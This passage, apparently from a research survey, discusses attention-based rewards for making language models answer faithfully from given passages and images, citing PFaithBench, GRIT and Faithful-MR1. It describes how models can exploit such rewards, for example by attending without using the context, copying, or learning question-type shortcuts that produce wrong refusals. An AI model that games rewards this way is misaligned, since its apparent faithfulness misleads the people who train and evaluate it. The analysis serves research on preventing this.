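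An attention reward might also encourage copying, because a model has to attend to the words it copies. Pham and colleagues did not measure attention, so this is a guess. Their remedy for copying gives credit only to supported sentences that the model wrote itself and that say more than the question does. It also compares individual sentences instead of whole answers. Across four models and five sets of questions, the median error rate of the models' own sentences fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. But the models also refused to answer less often when the passages did not contain the answer.

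### Declining to answer

A model that answers from a passage should decline when the passage doesn't contain enough information to answer. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests this with PFaithBench, which pairs each of 3,344 questions with two contexts. One contains the evidence, and the other is nearly identical but has the key information removed, made vague or replaced. The model should answer when given the first and say "I don't know" when given the second.

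Most models answer too readily. Llama 3.1 8B answered 48.7% of the time when it should have declined, and declined 8.7% of the time when it should have answered. The paper reports a clear lean toward answering in 35 of 39 cases, though the averages in its results give 34. Some models count twice because they were tested with and without step-by-step thinking. All the models sometimes gave the correct answer without the evidence, which suggests that they were using knowledge stored in their parameters.

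A reward for attention to the context does not train a model to decline when a passage lacks the answer. The passage is still about the right subject, so a model could attend to it closely, invent an answer and earn the same attention reward. A correctness gate would help only if the training data included unanswerable questions and counted "I don't know" as correct. GRIT's reward for low entropy could be a disadvantage, since a model may need to attend to the whole passage to tell that the answer is missing.

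Training a model to decline can also invite shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues used GRPO to reward Llama 3.1 8B for answering when the evidence was present and declining when it was missing. In one version, every sufficient context came with a question requiring several facts, and every insufficient one with a single-fact question. The model apparently learned to recognize the type of question. It answered 63.4% of the multi-fact questions that it should have declined, and declined 61.7% of the single-fact questions that it could have answered. When training included both a sufficient and an insufficient context for every question, these rates were 18.1% and 7.7%.

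### Gates, soft targets and causal checks

A correctness gate, as in GRIT, is one of three main ways to make attention rewards harder to exploit. It would have caught some of the damage in the copying experiment, where plain GRPO cut exact match by 18 points. It would not catch a correct answer that the model copied or recalled from training. In a knowledge conflict, the gate also has to count the passage's answer as correct. If it used the real-world answer instead, the model would be rewarded for answering "Germany" when given the altered passage about Taiwan.

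A soft target limits how much attention the model has to give. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) trains a special token, placed before the reasoning, to put 80% of its attention on marked regions of the image. If s is the attention on those regions, the loss is

L = −0.8 log s − 0.2 log(1 − s).

The loss is lowest at s = 0.8, where it is 0.50, and rises to 0.69 at s = 0.5 and 0.93 at s = 0.99. Like EASE-TTT's target, it therefore penalizes too much attention as well as too little. Adding the special token and this loss raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average over seven tests from 48.6 to 49.2. A soft target discourages extreme attention, but it does not ensure that the model uses what it attends to.

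A causal check tests more directly whether the model uses the image. In its second stage, *Faithful-MR1* hides the marked regions of the image and measures how much the model's prediction of each answer token changes. Tokens with large changes depend on the image. A correct answer earns the attention reward if those tokens give the image, on average, more than twice as much attention as the other tokens. This raised the average score from 49.2 to 51.3.

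The check determines where attention should be high, but the model is still rewarded for attention. It could earn the reward by attending less to the image at other tokens, without relying more on the image at the important ones. In a smaller model, giving this reward a weight of 0.1 made answers more consistent across different versions of the same image, but a weight of 1 made them less consistent than using no attention reward. Rewarding the change in predictions that causal attribution methods estimate would be closer to rewarding use of the context, but copied words also depend heavily on their source.

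A trained model can be tested without relying on attention by changing the evidence and checking its answers. DynaMath does this with ten visual variants of each problem, and a model gets credit only if it solves all ten. On this test, the attention reward in *Faithful-MR1* raised the score from 24.2% to 26.8%. In HallusionBench, models answer the same question about altered images. GRIT scored 47.7% on it, compared with 46.4% for DAPO and 47.3% for the untrained model.
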